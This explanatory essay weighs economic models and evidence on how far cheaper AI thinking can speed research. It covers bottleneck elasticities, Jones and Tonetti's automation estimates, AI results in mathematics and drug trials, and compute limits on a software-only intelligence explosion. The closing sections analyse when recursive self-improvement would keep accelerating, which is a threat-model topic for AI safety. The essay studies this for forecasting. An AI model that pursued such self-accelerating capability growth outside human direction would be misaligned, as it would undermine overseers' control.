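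This is good evidence that researchers who work together are complements. But the study varied people, not machines, as Jones acknowledges. He argues that the same principles apply to both. The method does apply to both, but the number could be quite different for machines. The effect of a weak co-author on a strong one is little help in estimating how soon a laboratory with unlimited thinking would run short of microscopes.

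Jones finds some support for −1 in Amdahl's law, from computer science. A program's running time is the sum of the times its parts take, so speeding up one part doesn't shorten the others. The law fits research in which each step has to wait for the one before, but it fits less well where a laboratory can run more experiments at once or skip some.

He suggests measuring θ directly, with benchmarks that split a real research project into many graded tasks. Experimenters could then vary the inputs to each task and record the effect on the whole project. Without such measurements for thinking and equipment, −1 is a reasonable guess for θ.

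### Why a speedup fades

All these multiples apply at the moment when thinking gets cheaper, with existing knowledge held fixed. New ideas may become harder to find as knowledge grows, an effect measured by φ in Chad Jones's idea production function.

Suppose technology is improving by 2% a year when thinking becomes free, which speeds up research ninefold, and research inputs stay constant afterwards. Growth jumps to 18% a year and then declines. If φ is −2, growth falls back to 2% after about 15 years, when technology is roughly twice as advanced as at the start. If φ is 0, that takes about 44 years, and by then technology is nine times as advanced.

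The size of the jump therefore depends on bottlenecks, and how long it lasts depends on diminishing returns. When φ is below 1, growth can rise permanently only if research inputs keep growing, including equipment if it and thinking are complements.

### Automation in past American growth

Chad Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti used the same kind of formula to study the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all needed, each done by either people or machines. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself brings no gain, because the two cost the same at that moment. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. This gives:

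growth in total factor productivity = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. In American private business, TFP grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital received 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's share of income gives about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than all of TFP growth. This leaves almost nothing for the baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of growth.

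They then imagine that firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving as they really did. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the same third of all tasks, but the other two-thirds would have limited growth, and capital's share of income would have fallen to nearly zero instead of reaching 42%.

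Their main estimates assume that σ is 0.3. The table gives the smallest share of TFP growth that each sector would have lost, for three values of σ.

| Sector and year in which automation stops | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture, 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade, 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
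| Software, 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Computers, 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |

A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. The percentages for 1987 are lower partly because the losses had less time to build up.

The result is more sensitive to the data on automation than to σ. No ready-made records show which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. For private business, the automated share rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast as these estimates, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation contributed much. Jones and Tonetti also have to assume that firms mostly automated tasks with above-average labour costs.

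The estimates have also changed between drafts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the February 2026 version, put automation's contribution at "around half" of past growth. The figures here come from the March draft, marked preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti published a newer version in November.

If the 87% figure is roughly right, it supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do a few of them. It doesn't show that capital mattered more than thinking, because people had to work out how to build better machines and put them to new uses. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve the machines.

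### Free cognitive labour and two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much the economy would gain if machines did all cognitive work with unlimited productivity. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they treat half of that, or a third of GDP, as payment for cognitive work. With σ at 0.3 and everything else fixed, they report that automating this work raises output by only 18%, though their formula gives 19%. The gain would be 50% if σ were 1/2, and output would more than triple if σ were 3/4.

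Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a later version of the calculation, in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and the gain is 19%. These figures match a σ of 0.2.

These are one-time gains in output, so they aren't comparable with the ninefold speedup in research. They also exclude any new technology that the extra thinking might produce. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which include such technology, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, which improves the machines further. Research in the simulations consists of the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, and φ is −2, so ideas quickly get harder to find.

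| | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

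Infinite income is a sign that the formula no longer describes a real economy, but it means growth explodes in the faster case. Chad Jones made that case even faster in slides from May 2026, with growth of 13% in 2040.

In the main version of the slower case, growth keeps rising for a very long time and eventually approaches 19% a year. Growth explodes if the strength of the feedback between ideas and machines exceeds 1. The strength is 0.95 in the slower case and 2.06 in the faster one, but the automation data are too uncertain for the difference between 0.95 and 1 to mean much, so growth in the slower case could also explode. The long delay before an explosion is a more reliable finding. Even with feedback at twice the threshold, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people still do some of the necessary tasks until then.

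In both simulations, machines take over physical tasks as well as mental ones, so neither shows what happens when only thinking gets cheaper. If people still had to do the physical work, the amount they could do would eventually limit growth. But AI may take over mental tasks far faster than machines took over tasks in either of the historical records that Jones and Tonetti use.

### A formula with no ceiling

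MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The calculation includes equipment and physical work:

growth of technology = α × (T^0.7 × E^0.3)^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so 100 times the effort brings only about 30 times the progress. The last term makes ideas harder to find as technology advances, and is equivalent to a φ of −1.4. Returns therefore diminish steeply, but thinking and everything else combine as a geometric average, so σ is 1 and there is no ceiling.

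If thinking were the only input, a tenfold speedup would require an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep up with rising difficulty, bringing the total increase to roughly 600-fold over the decade. If equipment and physical work stayed fixed, thinking would have to increase 80-fold at the start, which is 3.73 times the increase needed when thinking is the only input, and nearly 10,000-fold over the decade.

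MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI can supply this easily. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort. That is about ten million-fold in a decade, or 1,000 times what is needed.

If σ were 1/2, no margin would be large enough. With equipment fixed and a weight of 0.7 on thinking, unlimited thinking would raise total research effort only 3.3-fold, and duplication would reduce the speedup to about 2.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that σ is 1 without offering evidence, so their calculation can't settle the dispute with the economists.

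They also consider a less favourable formula, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort. Under this formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth about 13-fold, even if ideas don't get harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

They also argue that slow fields needn't hold back total progress. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Benjamin Jones argues that the economy depends most on the areas that improve slowest. For example, someone who survives cancer can still die of heart disease, so a large increase in healthy life requires progress against many diseases at once. Both arguments can be right. A century of progress in mathematics and software is possible without better hospitals, but it would improve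 people's lives much less than progress that included medicine.

### Equipment is partly a product of thinking

Assuming a fixed supply of equipment is pessimistic, because people can design cheaper microscopes. They can also plan experiments that need less equipment, reuse old data, or replace some experiments with simulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to planning the most useful ones.

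In the first example, with σ at 1/2, the speed with unlimited thinking was 3 × E. If better planning makes each experiment as informative as two used to be, this ceiling rises from 3 to 6. If it makes each experiment as informative as ten, the ceiling is 30. The dispute then depends on how much more researchers can learn from the same equipment, which probably varies a lot. A materials scientist may be able to simulate most candidates and make only the best, but a trial of a drug with a small benefit needs thousands of patients however well researchers design it.

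Cheaper thinking also lowers the price of equipment, because part of that price pays the manufacturer's engineers. Suppose thinking makes up a third of the cost of everything else that laboratories buy, and σ is 1/2 for the manufacturers too. When thinking becomes free, these goods cost 56% less. A laboratory that re-spends its savings can then work about 20 times as fast, instead of nine times. The full effect would be larger, because the manufacturers' own suppliers also pay people to think. Manual work, energy, land and raw materials are the costs that remain at the end of the supply chain.

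This is a serious objection to treating 3 or 9 as a permanent limit. But a better microscope design speeds up research only after someone has built and tested the microscope, so the limit rises over years. Human researchers have also been making equipment cheaper all along, so estimates based on decades of data already include some of this effect, though estimates from teams of co-authors don't.

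MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and expect AI to design robots that build factories, power stations and more robots. In one example, automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, which doubles their number about every two and a half years. The stock of equipment would then grow rapidly with little human labour, and the ceiling would rise with it. By then, however, physical work would be cheap as well as thinking.

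### Whether past elasticities will still hold

Any estimate of σ comes from changes much smaller than a millionfold increase in thinking. Coey objects that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, where success is most profitable. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change predicts the same when inputs are complements, so much of the new thinking would go into finding ways to use less equipment.

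Coey also doubts that the other parameters would stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better projects, which would raise the return on extra research effort. Both suggestions are sensible, but nobody can estimate the size of these effects from past data. Coey admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

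The history of computers is evidence for the economists' side. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% even as computing power grew rapidly. If computers had been good substitutes for other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on them. Companies had 25 years to reorganise around cheap computing, so this isn't just a short-run effect. But those computers did only narrow kinds of mental work, and AI might substitute for people much more widely.

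Jones and Tonetti also cite studies that mostly put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) at 0.3 to 0.7. Those studies cover ordinary goods and services, so they are only indirect evidence about laboratories. If σ were 0.3 and thinking made up two-thirds of research spending, making thinking free would speed up research at most 1.6 times with equipment fixed, or 4.8 times if the savings were spent on more equipment.

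Some optimists accept low elasticities but disagree about timing. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. Its author expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and the economy to grow at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy and other physical limits would still hold growth back, but a shortage of workers mostly wouldn't.

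In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870.

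## AI in mathematics and in laboratory science

By 2026 machine thinking was cheap enough to start testing Benjamin Jones's prediction that it would speed up pure mathematics far more than drug development. Results so far fit the prediction, but mathematics needs little equipment and also suits AI for unrelated reasons.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, most of them in the second half of 2026. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The annualized pace was therefore 16 times the record and more than 68 times the 1992–2025 average.

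The speedup in mathematics as a whole is probably smaller. Papers keep mentioning a problem while it stays open, so the list over-represents problems that people found unusually hard. Mathematicians also choose questions and build theories, which a count of solved problems doesn't measure.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. The unresolved zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Until 2026 mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. In October OpenAI published an AI proof that excluded them from a quarter of it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

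The October proof was part of a release in which OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, after trying about 4,000 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through many cases. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

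OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, including the failures makes the cost per result about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even the upper figure, which excludes the cost of training the model, is only about a month's pay for an American professor.

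This is strong evidence that thinking was the main limit in mathematics, because mathematicians got no other important new equipment in 2026 and demand for theorems did not suddenly rise. However, the extra thinking came from computers, so a company's accounts would record much of it as research capital.

Mathematicians can also use a new proof in further work immediately, while biologists often have to grow cells or organisms before they can build on a new result. The October release includes a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release.

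The pace may not last, however. Suppose a new model can solve a tenth of open problems. It would solve them within weeks, and the number of solved problems would then stall until someone built a better model or posed new problems. Six months of results aren't enough to distinguish a permanently faster rate from a temporary burst in which models solve the problems they are newly able to solve.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

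A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each needs n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks within larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach.

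| Method or bound | Exponent | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| Value many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how quickly the final improvements to the upper bound on the exponent came. People had taken 55 years to lower the bound from 2.81 to 2.371. OpenAI's collection contained a bound below 2.258 in late September 2026, and a paper dated 2 October lowered it to 2.25. On 24 November, a 111-page paper proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

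The November proof assumes that a faster method exists and derives a contradiction. With such a method, one could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network of small calculations that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough shrinking would make the network smaller than the minimum size that companion papers prove it must have.

OpenAI also wrote a proof of the exponent in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A reader then only has to confirm that a short formal statement matches the theorem. The Lean proof covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. The Lean proof also doesn't cover the paper's exact minimum for each matrix size.

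Mathematicians checked the October result by proving it again. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and three other researchers extended the result to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Shpilka (2026) published an explanation, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, less than four weeks after OpenAI's paper.

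The three-hour average is a poor guide to how much computing the matrix results took, because it covers the whole October release and hard problems can take far more. OpenAI said its result on the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours.

In October, only 42% of the released results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The next limit may be the time experts have to check the results without a Lean proof.

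None of this makes computers faster yet. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large, and Maier expects no change in practical computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also knows of no direct practical use for the October results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that some uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. That would take people a long time, unless AI systems also explain the ideas and apply them.

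### Ideas that wait for experiments

Evidence from other sciences is less dramatic. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini, listed over 2,600 specialised AI models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research. Someone who used to work 45 hours a week and can now do the same work in 38 is working about 18% faster.

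About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

A backlog can grow even when testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises this to 20 ideas and ten tests, the backlog grows by ten a month, although the laboratory gets 25% more results. The survey is therefore better evidence that ideas have outpaced tests than that AI has failed to speed up discovery. Some of the extra ideas may also be poor ones that scientists would not have written down before.

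In materials science, AI has predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. If 1,000 laboratories each made and tested one a day, they would need six years to clear the backlog. They would start with the most promising structures, so better predictions would still help, but only to the extent that scientists can tell which predictions to trust.

Scientists also use AI mainly for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

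### Drugs that reach patients years later

Alexander Oettl's *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) divides research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing something and testing it. For a drug, this means choosing a disease target, deciding how to act on it, finding a suitable molecule among about 10^60 possibilities and running clinical trials. AI has transformed the search for molecules, and Oettl argues that the bottleneck has moved to the trials. He puts these at more than ten years and about $2 billion per drug, although estimates of that size usually include earlier laboratory work and the cost of failed drugs.

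Oettl's formula doesn't quite match his argument, because it multiplies the productivity of the four stages. Making design 100 times as productive would then make research as a whole 100 times as productive, even if trials didn't change. Adding up the time each stage takes, as in the twelve-month project, describes a bottleneck better. If finding a molecule takes five years and testing it takes ten, finding it instantly only shortens the total from 15 years to ten.

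Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is an early example of AI use in drug discovery. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months, by early 2021. In 2025, a journal published results from the first trial designed to look for signs that the drug worked. The 71 patients in that trial took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, so most of the four years between the candidate and the published results went on other work, such as safety tests, earlier trials, recruiting patients and analysing the data. Some of that work might be easier to speed up than the treatment itself.

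Better molecules could also make the trials shorter. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The following example assumes that hospitals can recruit 100 patients a month and doctors follow each one for a year.

| | Drug with a small effect | Drug with twice the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needed | 4,000 | 1,000 |
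| Time to recruit them | 40 months | 10 months |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 52 months | 22 months |

The trial takes less than half as long, and most of the remaining time is the year of waiting. This is a concrete example of Amodei's argument that trials take so long because most new drugs barely work.

Thinking can also help by reducing failures. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI raised this to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if no trial got shorter. Measuring that improvement would take years, because researchers would have to wait for a large group of AI-designed drugs to succeed or fail.

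### Other differences between the fields

Mathematics is unusually easy to check because a computer can verify a Lean proof without waiting for a physical process. This also makes it a good subject for training AI, since a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that pass. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, believes, according to Oettl, that AI excels where there are vast numbers of possibilities to search, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulation. Mathematics meets these conditions, and so does some work that used to require a laboratory. AlphaFold can predict in seconds protein structures that took years of lab work to determine, because it learned from the many structures that earlier experiments had established.

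Part of the gap in AI progress between mathematics and laboratory science may therefore come from how easy the answers are to check rather than from how much equipment the work needs. Subjects such as philosophy could help separate the two explanations, because they need little equipment but their answers can't be checked automatically. If AI progress in these subjects also turned out to be slow, a shortage of equipment couldn't be the reason.

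The fields also used different AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic got their most striking mathematical results from internal models, and OpenAI tried its model on thousands of problems. Most of the scientists in the surveys presumably used public tools, and many used them in large part for reading and writing. If the internal models had been applied to biology as persistently, they might have achieved considerably more than the surveys suggest.

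The measures also differ. djbinder counted solved problems, while Codreanu and colleagues asked scientists how much time they saved. Saving time may not lead to more discoveries, and AI may make a new discovery possible without saving any time. Published papers are closer to a measure of output, and Oettl cites a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as others and received 4.8 times as many citations. But early adopters may be more ambitious or better funded, so AI may not explain the whole difference. The study also found that the range of topics shrank by 4.6%, which suggests some of the extra papers covered topics that were already well studied.

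Timing also makes the gap look larger. A proof found in October 2026 counts as a result that month, but a drug that AI designed then may not reach patients until the late 2030s. Like slow adoption, slow testing postpones the benefits of invention without necessarily reducing them. The absence of a comparable wave of new drugs by late 2026 is therefore good evidence that trials delay the benefits of AI's thinking, but much weaker evidence about how many more drugs will eventually reach patients.

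## AI research: thinking compared with computing power

AI research avoids most of the delays that slow drug development because it needs no patients or laboratory animals. Its main equipment is the computer chip. The historical dispute over thinking and research capital therefore narrows to one elasticity, which measures how well researchers' thinking can substitute for computing power.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. For example, to test a new training method for a language model, a team might train small models with and without it, repeat the comparison on larger models, and use the method in its next product only if the advantage remains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products.

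Successful ideas improve algorithmic efficiency, which means a company can get the same results with less computing power. Training a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about one 700th as much computing power in 2026 as in 2019, an improvement of roughly 2.5-fold a year.

### When better algorithms would be enough

A software-only acceleration is AI progress that speeds itself up through better algorithms while the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. Once AI can do researchers' work, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this loop with a version of Jones's idea production function:

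improvement in algorithms per year = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and θ (theta) is a constant. F is research effort, which combines thinking and computing power through the constant-elasticity formula. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 or less to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work, and φ again measures how much past discoveries help with new ones.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. The example in the table assumes that φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and thinking has half the weight in research effort.

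| σ | Condition for lasting acceleration | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ is more than 1 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | Keeps accelerating |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ × thinking's weight is more than 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | Jumps, then slows |
| Below 1 | φ is more than 1 | 0.4 | Jumps, then slows |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. But with φ above 1, a fixed number of human researchers would already have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ that high fairly implausible, so in their model a software-only acceleration realistically requires a σ of at least 1.

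### Opposite answers from the same four laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They studied how the laboratories' computing power per employee changed as computing got cheaper relative to pay. If computing power and employees are good substitutes, computing's share of spending should rise as it gets cheaper.

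When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly, they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, at 2.58. At that value, laboratories would use about six times as much computing per employee if pay doubled relative to the price of computing.

They then measured computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, each about as large as the training of the best current models, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

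An invented laboratory shows how the same spending can support both answers.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on pay | $1 million | $2 million |
| Spending on computing for research | $1 million | $10 million |
| Price of one unit of computing | $1 | 10 cents |
| Units of computing bought | 1 million | 100 million |
| Units needed for a full-size experiment | 100,000 | 100 million |
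| Price of a full-size experiment | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Full-size experiments the laboratory can run | 10 | 1 |

Computing's share of the laboratory's spending rose from a half to five-sixths. The price of a unit of computing fell over that time, so the share rose as one would expect if computing were a good substitute for human thinking. But the price of a full-size experiment rose 100-fold, and by that measure the share rose as one would expect if the laboratory couldn't do without such experiments.

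The estimate based on computing power uses better data. But accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate measured computing the right way.

The estimate based on experiments has a more serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so only headcount can change the number of experiments per employee. They accept that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and the later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't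 matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The two estimates point in opposite directions, and both use rough data from only four companies, so σ is still almost unknown.

### Davidson's case that computing power binds late

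AI research has no reliable estimate of σ, so some sceptics borrow one from other industries. Tom Davidson examines the results in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87. If computing power is fixed and thinking and computing have equal weights, these values cap software progress at between about two and 100 times today's speed. The table applies the same formula to smaller increases in thinking.

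| σ | Speed with 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |

Davidson disputes the low ceilings. With σ at 0.83, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast as now. He finds a ceiling of 30 somewhat implausible, and one below ten more so. Abundant thinkers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on an AI model a thousandth of the size. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, he argues, limited computing power does little to hold back progress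 until thinking has increased by a factor of thousands.

The table partly supports him. With ten times the thinking, the speed is about three times today's at either end of his range. But with 1,000 times the thinking, it is 10 times today's at one end and 32 times at the other, which is already a large difference.

He also distrusts the borrowed estimates because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and because they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he mentions, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This suggests that people in the field think better judgement would get far more out of the existing chips.

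Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, because businesses reorganise to use whatever has become abundant. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they have to run experiments to find out what works.

More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips, but a sceptic can argue that only near-frontier experiments, those close to the size of the largest models, count. Davidson's best evidence concerns these experiments. He points out that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithms did not improve any more slowly. This is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero for such experiments, although the number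 of researchers was growing and may have made up for some of the loss.

In a thought experiment from the discussion of his argument, everyone at an AI company thinks 30 times as slowly but has the same chips. Progress would presumably slow down a great deal, which suggests that thinking matters. It would also be a strange coincidence if humans already thought at exactly the speed beyond which faster thinking stopped helping.

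This argument is weaker than it seems, because when thinking and computing power are complements, slowing thinking down hurts progress more than speeding it up helps. With σ at 0.71, making thinking 30 times slower cuts the pace of progress to about a ninth, while making it 30 times faster only triples the pace. Someone can therefore believe that slow researchers would be a disaster and also that faster thinking could increase the pace at most sixfold.

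Davidson puts the chance of a very large software-only acceleration at 10% to 40%. He defines this as software improvements, made within a single year and without more hardware, that are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power. Although he argues against the sceptics, he thinks such an acceleration probably won't happen.

### Counting computing power in the returns to research

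Computing power can prevent a lasting acceleration even if there is no ceiling. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill showed this by assuming that σ is 1, as Davidson's earlier work did. They started from the returns to research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. If AI could supply all the research effort, returns above 1 would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

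They used rough figures for OpenAI after late 2022. Each year, its computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold. Computing accounted for about two-thirds of research costs and staff for one-third, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Returns to research effort were therefore just under 1.

But AI researchers supply only thinking. If computing power stays fixed, 10% more thinking raises research effort by a little over 3%, because thinking has a weight of one-third. The returns relevant to a software-only acceleration are therefore about 0.3, far below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill also used the number of published papers to estimate returns, and got values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Dividing these estimates by three brought them all below 1 too.

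Their result depends on the weight given to thinking as well as on the returns. If that weight were a half, returns would have to exceed 2 instead of 3. Their input figures also leave out academic research that companies use for free. Academic staff and computing probably grew more slowly than the companies' did, so including them would raise the estimated returns. Ho and Whitfill regard both the data and the formula as weak and argue for experiments instead. For example, a company could give randomly chosen teams different computing budgets and see how many useful ideas each team produces.

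### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI progress was already feeding on itself. Their team includes Whitfill and Wu, so the work isn't an independent check on those estimates. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI alone is enough to speed up AI progress, with no growth in human labour or computing power. They measure its strength by multiplying three quantities:

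strength of the loop = returns to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability from more efficient algorithms

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In Epoch AI's published scores, GPT-5 had 150 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro had about 159 in March 2026.

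Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. From past models, they estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient adds 0.065 points to the index. One extra point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency and, with returns of 1, about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each new point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15%.

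The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI sped up programming. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

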